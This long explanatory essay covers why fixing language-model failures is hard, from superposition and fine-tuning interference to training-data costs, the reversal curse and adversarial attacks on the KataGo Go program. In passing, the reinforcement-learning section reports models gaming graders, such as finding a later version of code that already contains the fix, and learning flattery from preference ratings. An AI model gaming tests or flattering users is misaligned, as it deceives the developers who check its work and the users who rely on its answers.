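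Liu and colleagues tested this with a toy model adapted from one that Anthropic published in 2022. The model compresses a long list of features into a few dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the original list. A training setting controlled whether it kept a few common features cleanly and dropped the rest, or kept nearly all of them with some overlap. When it kept nearly all of them, its loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, across a wide range of data. The researchers then examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The squared overlaps between the models' token directions also roughly followed 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91, close to the power of 1 that the toy model predicts. At that rate, doubling the width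 removes about 47% of that part of the loss.

This would suggest that repairs do less damage to wider models, but the argument has several gaps. Liu and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but did not fine-tune a model and check what else changed. They also treated each token as one feature and looked only at the last part of the network, which chooses the next token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of that last part but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference can predict how the loss changes when the width or the features change.

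In the toy model, the number of features with small overlaps grew roughly with the square of the width. These were mostly common features, while rare ones had larger overlaps. If language models work the same way, unusual knowledge, such as the fact that one has to bring the car to a car wash, is among the most easily disturbed. Width may also stop growing. Liu and colleagues note that models beyond 70 billion weights seem to have gained mainly in depth (the number of layers).

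Removing the overlap on purpose has drawbacks. French proposed an early remedy in which each memory used only a few of the network's internal units. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but such coding made networks worse at handling new examples and at telling inputs apart. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models of equal width had a lower loss when they had more superposition, and they suggest that developers encourage superposition.

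Features can also interfere with each other for reasons other than crowding. In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research lab, examined one of these models and found that features for Bible verses and dates were active while it compared the numbers. Chapter 9, verse 11 comes after verse 8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so these features pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When Transluce switched them off, the model answered correctly.

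A wider model would not necessarily avoid this mistake. The Bible feature was active because "9.11" looks like a verse number, just as a 9 looks like a 4 and a walk to the bakery looks like a walk to the car wash. More dimensions reduce the overlap between unrelated features, but when situations are actually similar, the model needs examples to learn which feature should count. Switching the Bible feature off permanently would presumably have damaged answers about the Bible.

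### Looking for the place where behaviours collide

If interference happens in particular parts of a model, a developer could protect those parts and train the rest. Two groups looked for such parts in 2026 and got rather different results.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. To find out which parts of a model each task relies on, they blanked out the words that mattered most (such as "tedious" in a film review) and estimated how much the resulting change in each internal connection affected the answer. Interfering with the 400 most important connections for each task reduced performance much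 more than interfering with 400 chosen at random.

Training on one task generally made the model worse at the others, and in all four models the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same parts, but there were large exceptions. In Llama-2-7B, the biggest of the four, judging restaurant reviews and answering questions about Wikipedia passages shared 44.5% of their important connections, yet training on the reviews lowered the question-answering score by only 0.59%. Training on the Wikipedia questions lowered the score on a translation test by 87.81%, although those two tasks shared only 3.5%. Overlap is therefore only part of the explanation. The gradient rule allows for this, because training on two tasks can push a shared weight in the same direction.

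Li and colleagues then tested this more directly by freezing the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuning everything else. In all nine runs, on two small models, the task that ordinary fine-tuning had harmed now scored higher, with gains from 2.05% to 84.34%. These gains are relative to the damaged score, so if ordinary fine-tuning had cut a score from 50 to 20, the largest gain would raise it to about 37.

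This supports the view that some of the interference happens through shared parts. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also frozen an equal number of randomly chosen components, because freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it. They also don't report how well the models learned the new task with those components frozen, and a repair that barely takes effect is not much use even if it protects old behaviours.

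They also found that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that mattered most to the task. Model editing depends on finding the right weights, and this result suggests that watching which weights move may not reliably locate a behaviour.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies interference between skills in language models whose weights are never changed by training. The researchers taught each frozen model small skills as soft prompts, which are blocks of learned numbers placed in front of the input. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits. Nearly all the skills worked well alone. When the researchers put two of them in front of the same input and asked for both operations at once, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they ran the model twice, applying one skill each time,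 average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

The researchers tried several ways of finding where in the model the failures arose. Copying internal numbers from a successful run into a failing one raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but the location that worked varied. When they fixed one location per model and used an indirect measure of success, copying beat all the comparison treatments in only 7 of 39 cases. Replacing the numbers at selected locations with their averages changed nothing in any of 32 cases. They found no single location that explained the failures, and leave open the possibility that the cause is spread across the model or lies somewhere they did not look.

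The two studies are compatible because they disturb the model in different ways. Li and colleagues froze all the components they had identified as shared by the two tasks, but recovered only part of the loss. The practical result is much the same, because neither study found a small region that a developer could protect to make a repair safe.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* also clearly demonstrates replay. The researchers repaired failing pairs by retraining one of the two skills on eight examples of the combined task. Without replay, the retrained skill usually no longer worked when used alone, with typical accuracy between 0.9% and 23.0%. With replay, which added eight examples of the skill's original task, it kept between 88.9% and 99.0%. Replay used twice as many examples, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the difference is very large. With 1,024 examples of each combination, plus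 replay, 26 of 27 pairs reached 95% accuracy on each of three models, and at the largest amounts of data no skill lost more than 5 points.

Replay preserved the skills, but the repair did not extend to pairings of skills left out of training. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers retrained it to use one skill after each of several others, with 256 combined examples for each pairing. Accuracy on that skill was then 90.4% when it followed skills included in that training, and 10.4% when it followed one that had been left out. To make the omitted pairing work as well as the others, a developer would have to add examples of it.

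## The view that repairs wait on training data

People who blame missing data would not be surprised by that last result. They think training is routine once the right examples exist, and that most of the delay comes from finding, writing, labelling and checking those examples.

The best-known statement of this view is Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a program. In a learned model, the training examples and a rough design for the network take the place of the source code, and training takes the place of the compiler. Most of the programming then consists of adding, correcting and cleaning examples. Karpathy writes that when a network fails in a rare case, developers add more labelled examples of that case instead of writing code for it.

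At the time, Karpathy led the Tesla team that trained its cars to recognise what their cameras recorded, and he came to call the team's routine a data engine. Cars sent back recordings of situations like those where the network had failed, people labelled the recordings, and the team retrained the network and sent it out to the cars again. According to *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), lecture notes from Full Stack Deep Learning, some people in such a team label data while others maintain the software that handles it.

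In *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, an interview from October 2025, Karpathy described this work as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. Around five years at Tesla produced two or three nines. His account is from memory rather than measurement, and the claim of equal work per nine may be optimistic. Each nine makes the remaining failures ten times rarer, so a team needs ten times as much driving to record the same number of them. The work per nine can stay constant only if the team gets much better at collecting examples, for instance by having more cars on the road.

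### Free text and paid examples

Developers get most of their pretraining text for almost nothing, by copying it from the web. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that the writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even then, the text for each model would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much.

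Kandpal and Raffel want developers to pay authors, and they chose low figures to avoid accusations of exaggerating. At their rate, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost about $86,000 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million, excluding printing.

Repairs often concern situations missing from this free text, perhaps including the trip to the car wash, so the developer has to pay for examples. Typing is a small part of the price. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, typing a thousand 100-word examples would cost about $214, but if each one takes an expert an hour at $100, they cost $100,000.

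### How a data repair proceeds

The developer first defines the class of failure, which includes working out why it is rare. Suppose a mistake occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It could come from a question that few people ask and the model always gets wrong, in which case a modest number of examples might help a lot. Or it could come from a question that everybody asks and the model almost always gets right, in which case more examples of the right answer would add little.

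Developers then need to collect the cases. They can search records of real conversations, which contain the typing errors and irrelevant details that invented questions tend to lack, or ask people or another model to write new ones. *Software 2.0* suggests tools that find examples on which the network is uncertain, so that people can label those first. Such a tool would be less useful for the car wash question, because a model can recommend walking with complete confidence.

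Labelling means deciding what the right answer is, which for a chatbot usually takes more than ticking a box. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, describes a project at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The article calls one of the writers Katya. Nobody told her whose model the work was for or what its purpose was, and the project ended within days of her joining. Writers who don't know which failure they are helping to repair presumably find it harder to choose useful cases.

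The developer then adds contrasting cases, like the bakery trip in the three-weight model, so that the repair doesn't overshoot. The best contrasts differ from the original case in one detail, such as where the car is. If the correct answer changes whenever that detail does, training can't reduce the loss just by making the model recommend driving more often.

Examples of behaviours to keep are the easiest part of the data to obtain, because the developer can reuse old training data or record the model's good answers to ordinary questions before the repair begins.

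Finally, the developer sets some cases aside for testing. It is safer to hold back whole kinds of errand, such as everything to do with vets, than to choose cases at random, because a random split could put a question about washing a van in the training set and a near-copy about washing a truck in the test. If the repaired model gets all 300 of 300 independent questions of a held-back kind right, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such questions. This no longer holds if the developer keeps adjusting the repair until the model answers those same 300 correctly.

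### What a thousand examples cost

In a hypothetical example, a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the developer wants 1,000 cases of it. Collecting them from ordinary use would take about 100 million uses. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce them in a day, but a medical tool that doctors use 10,000 times a day would need about 27 years.

Somebody also has to find the 1,000 cases among the 100 million. If a filter catches all of them but wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, it produces about 100,000 false alarms. At a minute each, an expert would spend almost 1,700 hours reading what the filter flagged, which costs about $168,000 at $100 an hour. Writing the cases from scratch is cheaper:

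| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,000 cases of the failure | 1 hour each at $100 | $100,000 |
| Write 1,000 contrasting cases | 1 hour each at $100 | $100,000 |
| Have a second expert check all 2,000 | 15 minutes each at $100 an hour | $50,000 |
| Rewrite the tenth that fail the check | 200 cases, 1 hour each at $100 | $20,000 |
| Total | | $270,000 |

The rate of $100 an hour is realistic. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* puts Mercor's average pay at $95. Some professions cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, which would raise the total to more than $1 million. The developer also pays the supplier's share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue,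 so an expert who earns $100 costs the developer about $150.

The price of a repair depends heavily on how many people can recognise a correct answer. The car wash repair would be far cheaper, because nearly everybody knows the right answer. *Feeding the machine* reports pay of around $30 an hour at Surge, another data company. At that rate, 2,000 examples taking five minutes each would cost $5,000.

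A large company can afford even the expert version. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and the $270,000 for one repair equals about four minutes of that spending. But ten such repairs would cost about as much as the training run of Olmo 3, so money is a serious obstacle for smaller developers and for anyone who has to repair thousands of failures this way.

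### What developers buy

Developers' spending on human expertise has grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, a competitor, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

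Developers also buy environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulation, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model can take actions. It comes with tasks, each with an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or use environments. They reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a good replica of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* puts the price of a simpler website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025.

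Prices in China are similar. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a record of a user's actions in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of work for around 10,000 yuan.

The computing can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates it for a model that attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens:

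500,000 × $15 × 64 / 1,000,000 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize, which sells tasks, concludes that developers should pay more for good ones. The total depends on its assumptions about length and price, but the argument is reasonable, because a faulty task wastes all the computing used on it.

Companies buy much of this material to give models new abilities, such as filing expense reports, and these totals don't separate that spending from spending on repairs. They do show that the largest developers can pay for examples, so a lack of money alone is less likely to explain why a particular failure persists.

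Buyers' complaints about quality support the view better, because a company can increase its budget faster than it can add people who reliably notice bad examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher wondered how to stop contractors from having a language model do the work. 虎嗅网 describes Chinese developers who trained models with and without a purchased dataset, discovered how messy some of the data was, and stopped dealing with the suppliers.

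### Examples that models write and grade

The main counterargument is that people need to do less and less of the work. In November 2025 Karpathy argued that the most important factor is whether a model can practise a task. In the passage Willison quotes, this requires that the model can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have them rewarded automatically.

Mathematics and code often meet all three. A person supplies a problem with a known answer, or a program with tests it should pass. A computer can then score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so people don't have to write out solutions. According to Karpathy's account of 2025, which Willison also quotes, this kind of training became a major new stage in building language models that year. It led models to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone labelling those steps for them.

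Practice works only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because common methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Rare mistakes are hard to fix through practice for the same reason. If a model gets a question wrong once in 100,000 attempts, only about one in 1,560 batches of 64 attempts will contain a mistake, so the developer first has to find wordings that make the mistake common.

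The grader also has to be right. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and said that it takes many rounds of correction. Correct solutions can also fail a bad test, even in programming, where automatic checking is supposed to be easiest. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that people had screened for quality. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using it, and that an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower.

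Most professional work can't be tested by running it, as code can. No objective test can establish whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, as 凤凰网 points out, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria, which a language model often applies. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is simpler but cruder. *Feeding the machine* notes that models trained this way tend to learn tricks such as telling users they have made an excellent point, when the developer wanted them to check their facts. Handshake is building automatic graders to reduce its reliance on people, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Experts still need to check that such graders agree with them.

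In a talk that Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy contrasts models' skill at code and mathematics with their advice to walk to the car wash. The summary connects this difference to what developers train with checkable rewards. In the 2025 post, which MarketNews reproduces, Karpathy lists tasks that need context and common sense among those where progress is slower.

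But a developer could easily produce car wash questions with checkable answers. A short program could combine 40 things that need servicing with five distances and five circumstances, such as "the car is already there". That gives 1,000 questions, and the program can work out each answer from the facts it combined. A language model could then vary the wording. This would cost almost nothing compared with $270,000, and it suits many logic failures, since their answers follow from a few stated facts. Developers can deal with the reversal curse in a similar way, by having a program or a model restate training facts in the opposite order. However, somebody has to think of the 40 things and the five circumstances, and the repair may not work in situations that the list leaves out.

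A model that writes examples without such a program can also pass on its own mistakes. If its answer is that people should walk to the car wash, that answer will go into the training data, and a grader built from the same model may mark it correct. Axios' *AI+* (2025) reports an extreme version of this approach, which Elon Musk proposed in June 2025. He planned to have xAI's model Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then to retrain it on the result. Grok would have had to detect errors that it might well have learned from the same corpus.

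Training data for rare physical events is even harder to get, because the events can't be produced on demand. A simulator helps if its makers already know how the people, vehicles and weather behave, but they may not. Waymo, for instance, needed recordings of real school buses after its cars had failed to stop for them. Data on much skilled work is also scarce. The article on Handshake gives the example of a petroleum engineer, who combines measurements from a well with old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Petroleum engineers have not left a public record of their work, as programmers have on sites like GitHub.

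Developers use both kinds of data. Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for examples from experts, according to 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026), while still relying heavily on text written by models. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor, which had just raised $750 million, and so has a financial interest in the claim. Revenue figures so far are consistent with it, but revenue would also rise if developers were buying a last large batch of expertise before automatic graders replaced experts.

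Some failures don't come from missing examples. OpenAI's goblins came from a faulty reward, and adding examples of goblin-free conversation without fixing that reward would have been a poor repair. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces models' cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, to three sources: the training text, the design of the network, and the people whose ratings guide reinforcement learning. Developers can reduce these biases by choosing better data, but the survey finds that they often return when the context changes. If logic failures behave the same way, a developer could pay for a thousand examples of errands involving cars, pets and bicycles, and the model might still advise someone to walk to the rental office to return a van.

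## The view that logic failures lie deeper than any patch

Some critics would expect the mistake about the van, because they think models learn patterns from their training examples without learning the rule behind them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued along these lines since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he restates the argument that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

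That essay's new evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found that a Claude model solved it with seven discs less than 80% of the time and hardly ever with eight. Giving models the solution method did not help. But Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, and readers commented that other chatbots had managed eight or nine. Song and colleagues mention a criticism that the experiment's design may have unfairly lowered the scores. Multiplication is a better test because researchers can control which problems a model trains on.

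### Learning to multiply

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but not four-digit by three-digit. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on. On four-digit by three-digit problems, it was right only 2% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Nouha Dziri told the magazine that if models really reasoned, "they should get the implicit algorithm".

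The researchers kept training long after the score on problems of familiar sizes had stopped rising, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems. Examples that showed every intermediate step didn't help with the larger problems either.

A model can get part of a multiplication right without learning the whole method. The last digit of 347 × 269 is 3 because 7 × 9 = 63, so a model can learn to produce it from only the last digit of each number. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3 had learned several such shortcuts. They also found that the partial calculations behind its correct answers had appeared more often in its training data than those behind its wrong ones. They conclude that it mostly matched parts of new problems to parts of problems it had seen in training.

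They add an argument about length. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, the chance of getting all n steps right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate per step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. This explains why long problems fail, but it doesn't show whether the model knows the rule, since a person who knows the rule well can still slip. The calculation also assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake.

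Another experiment gives reason to doubt that such failures are a fixed property of neural networks. According to Quanta Magazine, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested it on 100-digit numbers. It got about 3% right. When they added information about each digit's position in the number, accuracy rose to 98%. Training on more sums would probably not have achieved that, so critics are right that examples alone can fall short. But changing how the model received the numbers enabled it to go well beyond its training data.

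### The reversal curse

A much simpler rule has become the standard test of the critics' view. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models of the time could learn the first statement without learning the second.

Barrington and the film are inventions, so no model could have met them before. The researchers made up 30 such facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and wrote 30 paraphrases of each, always in the same order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked about each fact in both orders. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

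| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Scoring does not explain the zeros, and across four sizes of GPT-3 the right name was no more probable than a random one from the list.

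The training data also included 30 other people whose facts appeared in both orders. A model that learns rules from examples could have inferred from these that the remaining facts also work both ways, but the tested model did not. In a test on a small version of GPT-3, increasing the data to 40,000 sentences made no difference either.

The result was milder with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. It named the right child for only 33% of these parents, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people, which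 would lower the second score, but base models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

The formula for the loss explains most of this. For a model that reads from left to right, the loss on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" is roughly

−log p(Alice) − log p(husband | Alice) − log p(Bob | Alice's husband is),

where the bar means "given". Training makes Bob more probable after "Alice's husband is". To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model needs a high probability for Alice given Bob, and that probability appears nowhere in the sum.

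A simple model could store one score for each ordered pair of names, where a higher score makes the second name more probable after the first. When it trains on Alice followed by Bob, the slope of the loss with respect to the Alice-to-Bob score is p − 1, where p is the current probability of Bob after Alice. This slope is negative, so training raises the score. The slope for the Bob-to-Alice score is zero, so that score doesn't change. The dot product of the gradients for the two directions is therefore zero, and by the earlier rule about two behaviours, learning one direction neither helps nor harms the other. After training on 100 couples in this order, the model could still name any of the 100 women as Bob's wife.

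In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind most chatbots. After training in one direction, the model gives every candidate wife exactly the same score when tested in the other. In a large model, many facts share the same weights, so the effect of training on the reverse direction need not be exactly zero, but GPT-3 scored correct and random names about equally, which suggests that it was close.

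Models that learn by filling in blanks should then do better, because a blank can fall on either name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a blank-filling model, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, which reads from left to right, scored zero.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that training on blanks doesn't fully explain why these models handle reversed questions better. From "___ is B" the model learns to put A to the left of B, but the reverse question requires A on the right. They prove that in a one-layer model of this kind, a single number represents how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words appear. Training on the original sentence raises that number, which also helps with the reverse question, so the two gradients have a positive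 dot product with respect to that number. Experiments on two large blank-filling models gave results consistent with the theory.

### Does a remedy repair the rule or the facts?

The obvious remedy for a left-to-right model is to train it on each fact in both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. The training text gave each person's job in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and the models answered questions about jobs almost equally well in either direction. The text gave family facts in one order only, and the models did far worse on reverse questions about those.

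This repairs individual facts. It would also repair the rule if a model that had seen many facts in both directions could then reverse a fact it had seen in only one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* with 20,000 invented facts, 19,800 of which appeared in the training data in both directions and 200 in only one. A model trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token, scored near zero on the reverse of those 200. The 30 two-way facts in the GPT-3 experiment could have been too few for the model to learn the rule, but it is hard to argue that 19,800 were too few.

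The same paper describes a repair that did teach the model the rule. During training, the model sometimes saw a fact with a part blanked out and had to restore it. One version used a blank-filling network. The other kept the left-to-right design and put the sentence with the blank before the complete one. On the 200 held-out facts, these scored 100% and 99.5%. On invented celebrities like Daphne Barrington, pretrained models scored 86.4% and 45.0%. If the blank never fell on A, accuracy on the reverse question dropped to zero. The model therefore has to practise recovering A from B, but the developer can create that practice from the original sentence without writing a reversed one.

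Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the repaired models, expecting that a model that had learned the rule might store "A is B" and "B is A" as one fact. In both models the internal numbers for the two directions were far apart, and in the blank-filling network a fact resembled its reverse about as little as it resembled an unrelated fact. A simple classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. The models seem to store the two directions separately, although the classifier could detect only linear relationships and might have missed a more complicated link. If they are separate, a developer who later corrects a fact in one direction may leave the old answer in place in the other.

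Ma and colleagues tried to get reversal from ordinary training by adding sentences that contain almost no information. Their "identity bridge" links each name to itself, as in "The name of Bob is Bob". A table of scores for one couple shows why this might work:

| | to Alice | to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | x | 1 |

The original fact requires a score of 1 from Alice to Bob, and the bridge requires a score of 1 from each name to itself. Neither sets x, the score from Bob to Alice that the reverse question needs. Training of this kind tends towards the table that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be smaller when the rows resemble each other. The norm is √5, about 2.24, when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so training should fill in the missing score. Without the bridge, only the score from Alice to Bob has to be 1, and the table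 with the smallest norm has zeros everywhere else.

The researchers tested the recipe by fine-tuning a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names that were a single token and about 10% for names of three tokens. Training on the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. When asked for Bob's wife, the model often answered "Bob", because it had learned to copy the final name in the question. The sentence that worked was "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which comes close to stating the reverse fact without mentioning Bob. The model also needed a sentence like this for every couple, so the experiment leaves open whether it would reverse a new marriage that it had read about only once and in one order.

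For plain reversal, a developer may not care whether a fix repairs the deeper failure or only patches it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reversal improved greatly. This doubles the amount of text, but nobody has to find the affected facts or write anything new. Without such a step, they argue, the failure persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts appear so rarely that many never turn up in the other order. The same approach would not work for errands that need a car, because no program can generate every such errand.

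In its sections on formal logic and mathematics, the survey by Song and colleagues lists new training data among the remedies for six of the seven kinds of failure, including reversal, counting, arithmetic and combining two facts. For several specific relations, such as cause and effect, researchers first build a dataset to measure the weakness, then fine-tune on the same kind of data to fix it. The survey finds that training on altered versions of test questions works but is expensive and hard to extend to other subjects. New data may be a common remedy partly because it is convenient for a team that has already built a dataset.

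### A Go program that kept losing to rings

The board game Go offers an unusually clear record of what happens when developers retrain a model to fix a known failure. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat it, which researchers found by training a second program solely to win against it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it while KataGo plays as if the ring were safe. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

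KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. Another attacker won 91% with an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The developer added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, and the researchers beat the resulting network with a larger ring.

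Ring positions never made up more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training, which may have been too few to fix the weakness. The researchers therefore ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker. By the end, the defender beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched at a moderate depth, again by capturing a ring. Switching to a different type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

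Human players see the rings as one problem, and an amateur who has understood one can defend against the others. The defender seems to have learned each variant more or less separately, as Marcus and Dziri would predict. The comparison with chatbots is limited, though, because an attacker that plays huge numbers of games will find failures that ordinary opponents would hardly ever cause, and chatbot users mostly aren't trying to make the chatbot fail. Tseng and colleagues also think that KataGo's retraining made attacks harder and may have narrowed their range, so a repair can be well worth having even if a determined opponent can get around it.

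### Recall or deduction?

Defenders of language models reply that the reversal curse is a failure of recall rather than logic. They say the models can deduce "B is A" from "A is B", but can't retrieve "A is B" when the question mentions only B. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse, three of the four versions of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions. The smallest, with 350 million weights, scored 100% in one direction and about 97% in the other.

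That test was easy because the prompt included three worked examples and gave the right answer in the sentence just before the question, so a model could pass by copying. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) uses a harder version, in which the model must choose between two names after a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John". Models the size of GPT-2 can pick the wrong name even though the sentence states the fact.

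The study by Zhu and colleagues supports the defenders more strongly, because it separates the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. A model that has read "A is the father of B" needs to know that "son" is the inverse of "father" to answer "Who is the son of A?", but it still goes from A to B. With suitable training, their models got more than 95% of such questions right, although the text had never stated those answers. They failed when they had to go from B to A, even if the question used the word "father", as the text had, so their difficulty was with the direction and not with the meaning of the relation.

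GPT-2 also learned to complete sentences about families it had not seen, which is unexpected on the critics' view. The researchers gave it further training on invented families, then showed it a new father and asked it to complete the sentence about the son. It succeeded 6% of the time with no extra training, 38% after 30,000 training samples and 99% after 50,000. Varied wording also helped. In models trained from scratch on 10,000 samples, accuracy was 13.5% when each family appeared in one set of wordings and 95% when each appeared in ten. Enough varied examples can apparently produce a rule that works for new names, though the researchers caution that simple matching might solve some of these questions. Accuracy on a harder rule, that a father's father is a grandfather, reached only 47.6% after 100,000 samples.

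If recall is the problem, a developer can often avoid retraining by having the system look up the relevant text and add it to the prompt. That would work for the question about who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. It is less obviously useful for the car wash question, where the missing fact is so familiar that nobody would think to look it up.

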